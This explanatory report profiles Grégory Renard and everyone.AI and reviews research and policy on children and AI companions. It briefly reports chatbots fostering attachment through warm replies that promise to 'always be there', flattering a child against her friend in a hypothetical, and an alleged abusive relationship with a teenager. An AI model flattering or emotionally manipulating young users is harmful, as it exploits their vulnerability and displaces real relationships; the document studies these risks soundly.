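# Grégory Renard's interviews and talks on AI and children

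## Who is Grégory Renard, and what is everyone.AI?

Grégory Renard is a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) and the board president of everyone.AI, a nonprofit that studies and teaches the risks and opportunities of AI for people aged 0 to 25. His statements about children and AI have an audience largely because of this role. The nonprofit leads the iRAISE Alliance, an international alliance on AI and children, with the Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments, companies and charities together on international problems. The alliance's members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and twelve governments. When the alliance began in February 2025, under another name, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed Renard among its experts, alongside Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics.

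Most of the argument about children concerns generative AI, software trained on large amounts of human material to produce text, images or speech on request. OpenAI brought it to a mass public with ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot is a program, now usually built on generative AI, that converses in ordinary language. *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024), everyone.AI's first report, uses the broader term "conversational agents", which also includes robots and voice assistants.

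An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, confidant or partner rather than as a tool for a task. A fourteen-year-old who has a chatbot check her French homework is using a tool, but if she opens an app every evening to tell a character called Leo about her day, she has a companion, even though the software may be the same. Human-like design means features that lead users to treat a program as a person, such as a name, a voice or claims of feeling like "I missed you".

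### Renard's career

The most detailed account of Renard's earlier work is a short biography in his own words, published in Meetup's *Deep Learning class #1*, the notice for a class at Holberton School, a software engineering school in San Francisco. (Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, trains many-layered networks on data.) Renard described himself as an "artificial intelligence solutions architect" with more than 15 years of work on voice search, assistants for cars and data from connected devices. He had taught mathematics and co-founded xBrain, whose online platform let developers build assistants that respond to natural speech. He already expected the next step to be what he called "Emotional AI".

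Students in the class would install a software library, train a first model and learn how a computer recognises handwritten digits. The organisers printed Renard's biography beside that of Louis Monier, who founded the AltaVista search engine in 1995. They gave the date as April 13 without a year, but the library ran on Google's TensorFlow, released in November 2015, so the class took place in 2016 at the earliest.

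Renard mentioned neither children nor everyone.AI in that biography. Its subject is probably the man who now presides over the nonprofit, judging by the name and the field. If so, he comes to the subject of AI and children as an engineer and former teacher who spent years making machines easier to talk to. That background gives him some authority on how such products work and where they may go next, but no particular authority on how a child's mind develops. At everyone.AI, other people have that expertise.

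### Who does what at everyone.AI

The clearest description of Renard's role is in *everyone.AI INC*, a charity listing on Benevity, a platform through which companies and their employees give to nonprofits. In the listing, everyone.AI calls him "our Board President" and includes him among the AI experts whose insights went into its 2024 report. A board president normally heads the board that oversees a nonprofit, but may not run it day to day.

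Mathilde Cerioli, who leads the research, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and a master's degree in psychology. She published the 2024 report as Neugnot-Cerioli, with Olga Muss Laurenty as co-author. OECD's conference profile, *Mathilde Cerioli*, lists her as chief scientist and cofounder. Anne-Sophie Seret is the organisation's executive director. WISE's conference profile, *Anne-Sophie Seret*, also lists her as chief program officer of iRAISE. Her background is in sales and entrepreneurship, and she has worked with educational technology companies. Céline Malvoisin, a speech therapist, is chief learning officer.

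Whether Renard helped to found everyone.AI is less clear. French Morning, an outlet for French people living in the United States, announced a talk at which the organisation's "French cofounders" would present the 2024 report, and listed Cerioli, Seret and Malvoisin as the speakers. Renard may still be a founder, since a list of speakers for one event can easily omit somebody. Benevity lists him only as board president, so that is the safe title to use.

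Renard contributed to the 2024 report, but it is hard to measure how much. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed specialists in AI, product development, child development and neuroscience. They give the number of experts as 15 in the abstract and 16 in the description of their method. The interview times are also inconsistent. They report an average of 105.4 minutes and a total of 14 hours and 3 minutes, which makes eight interviews; sixteen would average about 53 minutes. They may have interviewed the experts in pairs, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Ten of the experts reviewed the text before publication.

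Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty present the AI experts' main forecast, that AI will spread rapidly through children's surroundings, as a collective one, so it cannot be treated as a statement of Renard's own views. His agreement with the report would also not count as independent support, because everyone.AI names him, its president, among the experts behind it.

### The mission and the age range

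The organisation says its mission is to anticipate the opportunities and risks of AI for children's development and to educate people about them. According to Benevity, it advises regulators and public institutions on guidelines and rules for AI that involves children, and it helps companies adapt and develop products with children's wellbeing in mind. It trains parents and educators to guide children through the digital world. The courses cover phones, social media and video games as well as generative AI, and they address risks such as addiction. The organisation also holds conferences on the ethics of AI and on which of its uses are desirable.

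An upper limit of 25 is unusual for a body concerned with children. In the Paris Peace Forum's project summary *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025), everyone.AI justifies the limit by saying that the brain is still developing, and is more vulnerable, until about that age. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty describe the biology behind this claim. Connections between nerve cells multiply in early childhood and peak at around age three. The brain then prunes little-used connections and coats nerve fibres in myelin, an insulating sheath that makes signalling more efficient. This process continues into early adulthood. During adolescence, the systems for emotion and reward mature faster than the prefrontal cortex, which governs decisions and impulse control. Teenagers who reason well in other situations therefore often take greater risks when a reward is on offer.

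Twenty-five is a round number for the end of a gradual process, and nothing in this account marks a threshold at that age. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty themselves place the crucial adolescent period at roughly 12 to 20. Setting the limit at 25 brings in university students and young workers whom the law treats as adults. everyone.AI's remit therefore covers both a toddler with a talking toy and a 23-year-old with a companion app, and few measures would suit both. The alliance it leads uses a lower limit, as its founding text opens with people under 18 and cites the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child.

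### From the 2024 report to the iRAISE Alliance

The May 2024 report was everyone.AI's first research publication. It covers entertainment, education and conversational agents, and its abstract ends by calling for international collaboration and regulation centred on children. The organisation gained a way to pursue these goals on 10 February 2025, when the Paris Peace Forum announced a global coalition on AI and children at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Forum and everyone.AI would lead the coalition jointly, with the support of the French Minister of International Partnerships.

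Nine governments took part at the start: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Plug and Play, Vivendi and EvidenceB. The charities and foundations included Common Sense Media, which advises American families on media and technology, and the NSPCC, the British child protection charity. The Forum said UNICEF and UNESCO, the United Nations agencies for children and for education, science and culture, were closely associated with the work.

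The Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* contains the Call to Action that participants gathered around. The Call to Action sets out seven principles, including child safety, privacy, age-appropriate design and tools for families. Its objectives include shared guidelines for AI products that children use, long-term studies of the effects, a standing network of experts and better teaching about AI. The founders also warned that generative AI can mimic human relationships and that children may form unhealthy attachments to it, so AI companions were on the agenda from the start. The Call to Action has no deadlines or penalties. Membership shows that a company has agreed to take part in the discussion, but doesn't show that its products meet the principles.

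The coalition and the iRAISE Alliance are almost certainly the same body under two names. The Forum now presents the coalition's Call to Action, with the same founding participants and experts, under the heading iRAISE. Seton Hall Law's biography *Mathilde Cerioli* credits her with helping to launch the "Beneficial AI for Children Coalition" with the Forum, while her OECD profile credits her with helping to launch the iRAISE Alliance with the same partner. The new name was in use by March 2026, and the organisers still use "coalition" and "alliance" interchangeably.

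Membership has grown under the new name. By June 2026 iRAISE counted twelve governments, the original nine plus Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Uruguay. It also listed Microsoft among its companies, along with research bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and ETH Zurich. Neither Character.AI nor Replika, two of the best-known companion services, appears among the listed members or the founding participants. The companies in the alliance mostly make general-purpose models and chatbots, which young people may use as companions but which their makers sell mainly for other purposes.

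In 2026 the alliance turned to human-like design. In New Delhi, around the India AI Impact Summit, it released a report on adolescents and "anthropomorphic" (human-like) AI, which Cerioli directed as iRAISE's chief scientist. At the event, according to Paris Peace Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Forum's director of policy initiatives, Adrien Abécassis, argued that people are "hardwired" to treat conversational systems as human. He concluded that developers must build safety into the models' behaviour and that outsiders need measures they can audit. Staff of Children and Screens, an American organisation concerned with digital media and child development, contributed to the report (Children and Screens, *Adolescents and Anthropomorphic AI*).

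At the same summit the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, invited scientific contributions to the work of the G7, which France chaired in 2026. The two organisations responded with a second joint work, a survey of generative AI's effects on minors. According to Children and Screens' *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*, dozens of international experts endorsed it. Media India reported that 95 young people from around the world had developed a youth manifesto through iRAISE, to be launched at a G7 event on children and AI. In June the Paris Peace Forum (2026) said that the alliance's work would feed into the Forum's annual meeting that November. Loupia (2026) reported in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to a charter at that meeting.

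The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI is a separate body with a confusingly similar name. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) records that France, Spain and Kenya chaired its launch on 10 July 2026, with 18 states and several United Nations agencies as members. States lead that coalition, while everyone.AI and the Forum lead iRAISE.

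### Funding and ties to companies

It is unclear who funds everyone.AI. It can receive donations through Benevity, and the organisers of the talk covered in French Morning charged no entry fee but accepted donations. Neither Benevity nor the Paris Peace Forum names a funder. The Forum lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the McGovern Foundation, which gives grants for work on AI, as participants in the coalition, but it mentions no payment from any of them to everyone.AI. This evidence does not show whether AI companies finance Renard's organisation.

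Its working ties to industry are better documented. By its own account, everyone.AI has partnerships with "leading tech companies", and advising companies is one of its three lines of work. French Morning reports that Cerioli also consults for leading educational technology and gaming firms. These ties are useful because guidelines on how a chatbot should behave with a thirteen-year-old will achieve little unless chatbot developers adopt them. But everyone.AI also advises the regulators who may have to impose rules on those companies, and an alliance that depends on voluntary membership has some reason not to drive its members away. A published list of donors and consulting clients would let outsiders judge how much that matters.

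## What has Renard said in public, and has his emphasis changed?

A limited search found no interview, podcast, opinion article or recorded talk by Renard in French or English. He has probably given several talks, because Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty describe him in their list of experts as a "TEDx, Stanford & UC Berkeley Speaker", but they give no titles, dates or subjects. The only documents that can be traced to Renard himself are the short biography for the Holberton School class and the Holberton-Turing Oath, a 2018 ethical pledge he wrote with two others.

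### Statements on AI in general

The biography contains the only forecast that can be attributed to Renard, that "Emotional AI" would be the next step. The evidence that the forecast is his goes beyond the shared name and field. Louis Monier, whose biography appeared beside Renard's in the class notice, was also among the AI experts consulted for the 2024 report, and the oath shares the school's name. The board president also has more than 20 years in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, which fits the earlier work on voice search and assistants.

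Whether the forecast was right depends on what he meant. If he meant software that expresses feeling convincingly enough for people to respond to it, he was right, as AI companions show. Software that reliably recognises what a user feels would be a harder test, and machines having their own feelings would be a different claim. One phrase in a short biography isn't enough to tell which he meant, or whether he thought the development would be good for people.

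Renard wrote the oath with A. Jean and S. Dadian. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty cite it to support a recommendation to empower developers to create ethical AI "rather than relying on regulators". They compare such pledges to the Hippocratic Oath and to the ethics exams that clinical psychologists must pass, but acknowledge that nobody yet enforces the AI versions. Renard was among the experts who reviewed the text, yet it misspells the oath's name as "Humberton-Turing", so he may not have read that passage closely.

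The report's wording favors developers' ethics over regulation, but co-writing an oath does not commit Renard to that preference. A person can want both ethical developers and regulation, and everyone.AI advises regulators.

A doctor's oath has the backing of licensing bodies that can end a career, but AI engineers generally need no licence. Suppose a company asks an engineer who has taken an AI oath to make a companion chatbot tell teenagers "I missed you" so that they come back more often. She can refuse, but her manager can give the job to someone else. The oath would change the product only if employers insisted on it or enough engineers refused the same work.

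There is little sign that the 2018 oath became standard. In Time's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, an opinion writer complains that AI engineers still graduate without any such pledge and proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026) describes another oath on the Hippocratic model, which Lyndon Drake, a chaplain and research fellow at Oxford, is developing as an ethical framework for humanity's use of AI. The idea still has supporters, but they would have less reason to write new oaths if the profession had already adopted Renard's.

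### Statements on children

No public statement by Renard about children was found, so no argument, evidence or advice to parents can be credited to him. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty do not attribute any interview remark to him by name, and they cite only one work of his, the oath.

Renard's colleagues, not Renard, are the ones documented as speaking publicly on this subject. For example, Cerioli and Seret gave a talk in French at the Paris AI summit, and the podcast Génération Parents' *Intelligence artificielle* later carried the talk. What his colleagues said is not evidence of Renard's own views.

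### Has his emphasis changed?

These fragments do not show that Renard went from looking forward to emotional machines, to worrying about ethics, to leading a nonprofit concerned with children. Even their order is uncertain, because the class notice has no year and Renard may have written the biography after the oath.

The audiences also differ. He wrote the biography for people about to train their first model, who had no particular reason to expect his thoughts on childhood, and the oath was a professional pledge. He could have held the same views about children throughout. Showing that he changed his mind would require two dated statements on the same question, most likely from his TEDx and university talks.

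## What does everyone.AI argue about children, and does the evidence support it?

The arguments everyone.AI makes about children come from Renard's colleagues, above all Mathilde Cerioli. They argue that AI is changing the environment in which children's brains develop, and that a child who relies on a machine for thinking or friendship may not learn to manage either without it. Recent research supports parts of this. Many young people confide in chatbots, and in one large experiment an AI tutor left students worse at mathematics. Nobody has yet shown that AI companions damage children's social development, and some young people probably benefit from them.

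### The argument of the 2024 report

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty argue that experience shapes the brain throughout its 25 years of development. Some abilities, such as sight, need input that almost every child receives. A baby born with cataracts misses some of that input and can have lasting visual problems even after doctors restore its sight. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty expect AI to affect mainly abilities that depend on what a particular child happens to do, such as playing an instrument or speaking several languages. Timing matters too, because children learn certain skills most easily during "sensitive periods".

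Next, everyone.AI argues that AI changes how children spend their days. Children use products made for them and products made for adults, and their parents' devices keep interrupting family life. Time with a machine can also replace play, conversation or sleep, which researchers call displacement. The organization warns that small changes may affect skills that seem unrelated, because skills depend on one another. For example, a child who handles fewer objects may develop weaker fine motor skills, which tend to go together with planning and self-control.

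The early steps of the argument are well supported, but they don't show how much AI matters. To show how strongly surroundings affect children, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty cite research on deprived orphanages and the Abecedarian Project, an American programme of the 1970s that gave poor children better nutrition and a more stimulating environment. Both involve very large differences in care, and an hour a day with a chatbot may make far less difference, or none.

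The authors had little direct evidence on that point in May 2024, when ChatGPT was 18 months old. They relied on interviews with experts and on research into older technologies, and they call their predictions hypotheses. They did not choose the experts at random or review the literature systematically. Their appendix names only 14 experts, nine of whom worked in AI, technology or products. The panel was therefore better qualified to predict what companies would build than how the products would affect children.

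### Expected effects and benefits

everyone.AI's main concern for children under three is language. Toddlers learn little from screens and rely on an adult who responds to what they do. Children under five may ask a voice assistant where they left a toy, not realising it cannot know. Preschoolers also copy a robot's pointless actions, as they copy people's. From about five, children tend to trust machines over people as sources of information, so a confident wrong answer may mislead them.

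Everyone.AI expects adolescents to have particular trouble putting down products that offer quick rewards, because their self-control is still developing. It also expects children of many ages to become attached to human-like machines, and suggests that a child whose robot breaks might grieve as if a pet had died.

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty also acknowledge that AI can have substantial benefits. They cite studies in which children learned more from a television programme when its main character could converse with them, and they expect fast, specific feedback to help older students. They think speech and image recognition could change the lives of disabled people. They note that social robots have improved some social skills in autistic children, but they knew of no randomised trials with other children.

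They raise an objection themselves, that every generation worries about the next, and quote Horace's complaint from 20 BC. They answer that AI is arriving at unprecedented speed. Speed is a good reason to start research early, but it does not make harm more likely.

The research on earlier screens is mixed. Action video games seem to improve visual attention but may also increase impulsivity. In one long-term study, each extra hour of television at age two went with 7% less classroom engagement and 6% lower mathematics proficiency by fourth grade. The researchers followed the same children for years, which is better than a single survey, but they didn't control how much television the children watched, so other differences between families may explain the results. The authors find most agreement on short-sightedness, poor sleep and inactivity. These problems come from long hours with any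 screen and have little bearing on whether a chatbot makes a poor friend.

### What the 2026 Mapping changes

Cerioli wrote the later *Mapping of GenAI Impacts on Child Development* with Daniel Hipp of Children and Screens. It was launched at a webinar on 21 May, according to Children and Screens' *Shaping GenAI's Impact on Child Development* (2026). The 2024 report was organised by type of product, but the Mapping is organised by age: 0 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 18. It stops at 18 instead of 25.

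For each age group, Cerioli and Hipp ask which abilities a child is building and whether AI supports the child's own effort or replaces it. Active for Life's *What parents should know about generative AI and child development* describes how this works for younger children. AI affects babies mostly through their parents. A sleep tracker may help a father respond to his daughter or keep him looking at his phone. Between three and six, AI may help with language and play if an adult guides its use, but children of this age readily believe that a fluent voice has a mind. From six to twelve, children use AI for homework, games and talking with friends, and a product's default settings largely determine whether it makes them think or lets them avoid thinking.

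Asking how children use AI is more useful than asking whether it is good or bad for them. If two ten-year-olds use the same chatbot for the same fractions exercise, and one asks for a hint while the other asks for the answer, only the first gets much practice.

The Mapping, however, adds little new evidence of harm, because it gathers existing research and expert opinion. Its subtitle refers to an "emerging scientific consensus", but the experts who endorsed it were not all independent of its authors. Children and Screens lists Sonia Livingstone as an endorser, and she was also a founding expert of the alliance. TLC Lab, a research group whose members helped with the text, says one of them works part-time for everyone.AI. Agreement among experts is a reason to take the risks seriously, but it can't show how large they are.

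### What Cerioli and Seret have said in public

In their talk at the Paris AI summit, Cerioli and Seret discussed AI's effects on the developing brain, its role in education, why children become attached to machines, and how algorithms and voice assistants influence children's social lives. They also gave advice on sensible use. Génération Parents lists these subjects without attributing any to one speaker.

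Cerioli states her own position more clearly in OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), a recorded panel from June. She said that two years earlier, parents and teachers had mainly worried about cheating on homework, but now at least half of teenagers occasionally used AI for companionship and more personal questions. She also said experts had foreseen this because they knew how adolescents form attachments and one-sided relationships, though they had no direct evidence about children and AI. The 2024 report did warn of unhealthy emotional dependence, so her claim is fair. The experts also predicted that emotional reliance would be "the next big thing in mental health", which is still unproven.

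Cerioli then read out a typical exchange in which a teenager tells a chatbot that it is like a best friend. The chatbot replies that it is an AI and can't experience friendship quite as humans do, but adds that it truly enjoys their conversations and will always be there. She argued that the disclaimer achieves little when the rest of the reply invites attachment. She could not remember which model had written the reply, but said that they all respond in much the same way.

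### A hypothetical quarrel between friends

Suppose a twelve-year-old called Inès finds out that her friend Zoé went to the cinema without her. Inès tells her AI companion, which always agrees with her, and it replies that Zoé was selfish and Inès deserves better friends. Inès feels better. The next day she goes back to the companion and avoids Zoé at school.

According to everyone.AI's argument, Inès has missed a chance to practise repairing a friendship, which includes hearing an unwelcome account, recognising one's own part in a quarrel and tolerating the discomfort until it is settled. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a report that lists Renard among its contributors, explains that disagreements are useful because they produce what psychologists call prediction errors, mismatches between expectation and outcome that push people to revise their beliefs and behaviour.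 If Inès had spoken to Zoé, she might have learned that Zoé thought Inès was busy, or was still hurt by something Inès had said. The concern is that avoiding such conversations becomes a habit that lasts for years, since missing one would hardly matter.

A chatbot could also send Inès back to her friend. At a two-day iRAISE workshop, participants compared two replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both suggested the same calm words for her to use. The restrained reply ended by suggesting she talk to a trusted adult. The warmer one included an invented memory of jealousy "at your age" and asked her to report back on what her friend said. Participants consistently judged warmer replies of this kind riskier, even when the advice was sound. But they had already heard briefings on the risks of AI companions, they wrote the replies themselves instead of taking them from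 real products, and nobody measured what teenagers did after reading them.

Researchers could test the argument by giving comparable children an agreeable companion, a restrained one or none, then recording how many quarrels they resolve over a year and how well they understand a friend's side. If the children with the agreeable companion did just as well, and continued to do so after losing access, that would count against everyone.AI's claim. So would finding that most children complained to the companion and then talked to the friend anyway.

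Much depends on what Inès would otherwise have done. If she would have lain awake and told nobody, the companion has not replaced any practice. A loyal human friend who always took her side might do as much harm. There is also little research on children like her. Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding The Impacts Of Generative AI Use On Children* that most studies cover adults and teenagers, which leaves a gap for ages 8 to 12.

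### How common is this kind of use?

Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 young people by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, in which 64% of those aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, mostly for schoolwork and information. Thirty-five percent said that chatting with one felt like "talking to a friend". The figure was 50% among vulnerable children, a group that included those with special educational needs or health conditions requiring professional help. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it. Some children may also have been describing the software's friendly tone rather than any dependence on it.

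Parents often don't know about this use. Euronews' *Les enfants français utilisent bien plus l'IA que leurs parents* (2026) reported a French YouGov survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used AI such as ChatGPT, but only 26% of parents knew.

Cerioli's estimate that half of teenagers use AI for companionship is at the high end. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, about half of American teenagers reported using AI companions regularly, but fewer did so for social interaction and emotional support. UNICEF (2026) estimated from data in ten countries that at least 20 million children had used AI, and that about one in ten asked it for advice on things that worried them. SRCD's *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a society of child development researchers, describes schoolwork and information as the main uses and reports that a growing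 number of children seek companionship and support.

The figures probably vary mostly because the survey questions differ. A teenager who once asked a chatbot about a crush could count as using AI for companionship, and so could one who talks to it every night. These surveys show that such use is common enough to study seriously, but not that half of teenagers are dependent on it.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

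Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company and finding it hard to cut back. Fang and colleagues (2025) studied it in a four-week randomised experiment with 981 adults. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that participants who spent more time each day with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence.

The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but the participants largely decided how long to talk. The result is therefore weaker than "randomised" suggests, because heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The participants were also adults, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

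There is better evidence that human-like design causes attachment. In a four-week study of adults, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how relational an AI's replies were. More relational replies led participants to show more signs of attachment and to see the system as a companion instead of a tool. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adolescents with worse family and peer relationships, or more stress and anxiety, were especially drawn to relational chatbots. These findings support Cerioli's concern about the reply she read aloud. But attachment isn't harmful in itself, and an isolated teenager may benefit most from a patient listener.

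Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that conversational agents may reduce depression and distress, although the studies were short and their results varied widely. She also cites tests in which consumer chatbots responded inconsistently to adolescents' health crises, with companion products a particular concern. Good results from a program built and tested for therapy are weak evidence that a character app will help a fifteen-year-old.

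The benefits and risks may also be hard to separate. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found that the same human-like behaviour was linked to both in all five types of outcome it covered. If so, making a chatbot less human-like would remove some of the benefits to children along with some of the risks.

There is now some direct observation of the youngest children. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre at Cambridge spent a year studying how children under five interact with generative AI toys. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the toys could be poor at pretend play, misunderstand children and respond inappropriately to their emotions, but might support language. These findings fit the expectations in the 2024 report, both good and bad. They are evidence that the toys work badly in some situations,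 but don't establish whether the toys have any lasting effect.

Relationships remain a small part of the discussion. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed just over 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* reports the lab's finding that only 5.26% of published research dealt with AI's effects on relationships and attachment. That figure is misleadingly precise, since it probably represents about two documents, and it doesn't measure the scientific literature as a whole.

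### Learning and cognitive offloading

The strongest evidence for everyone.AI's argument concerns cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. *Generative AI can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints and held back answers, and some without AI.

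Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice and about as well as the group without AI in the exam. Neugnot-Cerioli takes this as support for tools that guide effort over tools that replace it, and the experiment supports her. The researchers controlled who got which tool, and the participants were teenagers, so the two usual objections to research in this field don't apply.

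The hints prevented the loss but did not raise exam scores, so the experiment supports the promise of AI tutoring less strongly than the practice scores alone would. It also covered only one subject over a short period, and did not test whether students became less able to think for themselves in general.

A much broader review by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, was more critical of AI in education. It drew on hundreds of research articles, and on interviews and focus groups with students, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries. According to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), the reviewers concluded that the risks currently overshadow the benefits, but that the damage is "fixable". Interviews are good for finding problems that a mathematics exam would miss, such as a student no longer trusting her own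 essays, but less good for establishing how often AI caused them. The overall balance of risks and benefits also depends on how the reviewers weighed very different outcomes against each other.

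## What should be done about AI companions for young people?

Proposals for AI companions include banning some uses, setting a minimum age, limiting how chatbots may behave, certifying products for children, and relying on companies' promises. The strongest case is for limits on chatbots' behaviour, backed by independent tests before and after release, because these would still allow homework help while restricting the features that seem to cause attachment. Nobody has yet shown that such rules would make children better off. A charter published in Paris in November 2026 appears to be much weaker than these rules.

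### The French announcements of November 2026

On 20 February 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, asked a government advisory council to set up an expert commission on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*, the commission's nine members included two professors of psychiatry. The commission held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators and child protection groups.

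On Monday 9 November, the day before the commission reported, President Emmanuel Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that France should ban uses of AI that put children at risk. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he meant risks to their mental health and their brains. The same day, according to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026), he announced that AI companies would agree in principle to an audit and "pre-certification" before their models reached children.

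The commission delivered its 18 recommendations on Tuesday 10 November, as the two-day Paris Peace Forum opened. That evening the president's office published the charter. Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) has a preamble, common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. Its annexes cover how to organise that research, which evaluation methods to use and how to communicate the results.

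The charter seems weaker than Macron's announcement. Le Courrier de France reports that the charter does not contain the word "certification" and that companies will do the testing themselves before release, "where relevant". The newspaper describes itself as entirely AI-produced, which makes it a weak source, although it quotes the charter's wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic were due to join the charter, but a limited search found no confirmed list of signatories and no penalties for violations. EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

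Two other texts from the same days are easy to confuse with the charter. The first, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), was published on 9 November and concerns advanced AI in general. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. This does not show that they signed the children's charter. The second is a declaration for governments, which dozens of countries signed on 10 November, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

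There is no sign that Renard, everyone.AI or the iRAISE Alliance helped draft or signed the charter. It carries the name of the state-led Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) says the coalition also includes technology companies and civil society groups, so everyone.AI could belong to it, but no evidence of membership was found. The strongest link is the Paris Peace Forum, everyone.AI's partner in iRAISE, which hosted the November meeting.

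### What the commission recommended

The commission went further than the charter. It wants consumer generative AI to pass a risk assessment by experts from several disciplines before it goes on the market, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). It also wants excessive flattery and human-like behaviour to be strictly limited from the design stage.

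Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, adds that independent evaluations would continue after release. Authorities and approved researchers would get access to data on how models are trained, used and monetized. Services open to minors would have to block dangerous requests. The principle behind the package, according to the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique, is that the burden of protection should not fall on users or the people around them.

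Some of the figures used to promote the report are much weaker than they look. The council's summary cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the claim that writing with a chatbot would reduce "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. Le Courrier de France explains that the researchers used electrodes to measure how information flowed between brain areas while 54 adults in Boston wrote essays for 20 minutes. The measurements differed by "up to" 55% between two of the three groups. The study included no children, and the researchers reject the word "damage".

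The summary also says that 92% of adolescents spend more time on these tools than they would like. That figure comes from a survey of 764 young users and includes anyone who said so about at least one of four kinds of tool. The figure for ChatGPT and similar chatbots was 45%. A third claim, that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent, is based on 11 people out of 107.

None of this refutes the recommendations. An independent assessment before release would be reasonable even if no teenager were yet dependent on an AI companion, because it is meant to find problems early. But a ban would need evidence that the harm is serious and common, and the figures don't provide it.

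### Lawsuits and laws in the United States

The suicides of two teenagers have driven much of the debate in the United States. Sewell Setzer, 14, had long conversations with a character on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, had long conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. Setzer's mother alleged that the chatbot had kept up an abusive emotional and sexual relationship with her son.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled her case and others, but the settlements do not establish that they were liable. OpenAI disputes the Raine family's claims and argues that Adam should not have used ChatGPT without his parents' consent. Le Courrier de France, which gives this account, says that no court has ruled on the accusations. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Because companions are meant for long conversations,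 this is a serious weakness in any product that teenagers use as one.

Some states already regulate AI companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

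The crisis protocols address the most urgent danger, but the break reminders may do little, because a girl who talks to her companion for forty minutes every night would never see one.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that this could amount to a total ban for minors.

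Later that month Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, so a fifteen-year-old who lost access to Character.AI could still confide in ChatGPT.

### Should governments ban risky uses?

Macron argues for a ban as a precaution, because children endangered by a use of AI should not have to wait for years of research before somebody stops it. Some uses are easy to identify and have no legitimate purpose, such as generating sexual images of children. Le Hénanff said in June that the G7 countries had agreed on an absolute ban on these.

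Companionship is much harder to define. A fourteen-year-old may ask the same chatbot about French verbs and about a falling-out with her father. She could keep using it if a ban covered only apps sold as companions. A ban on every chatbot that can hold a personal conversation would take away her French tutor too, along with whatever help isolated young people get from chatbots, which the commission counts among the benefits of generative AI.

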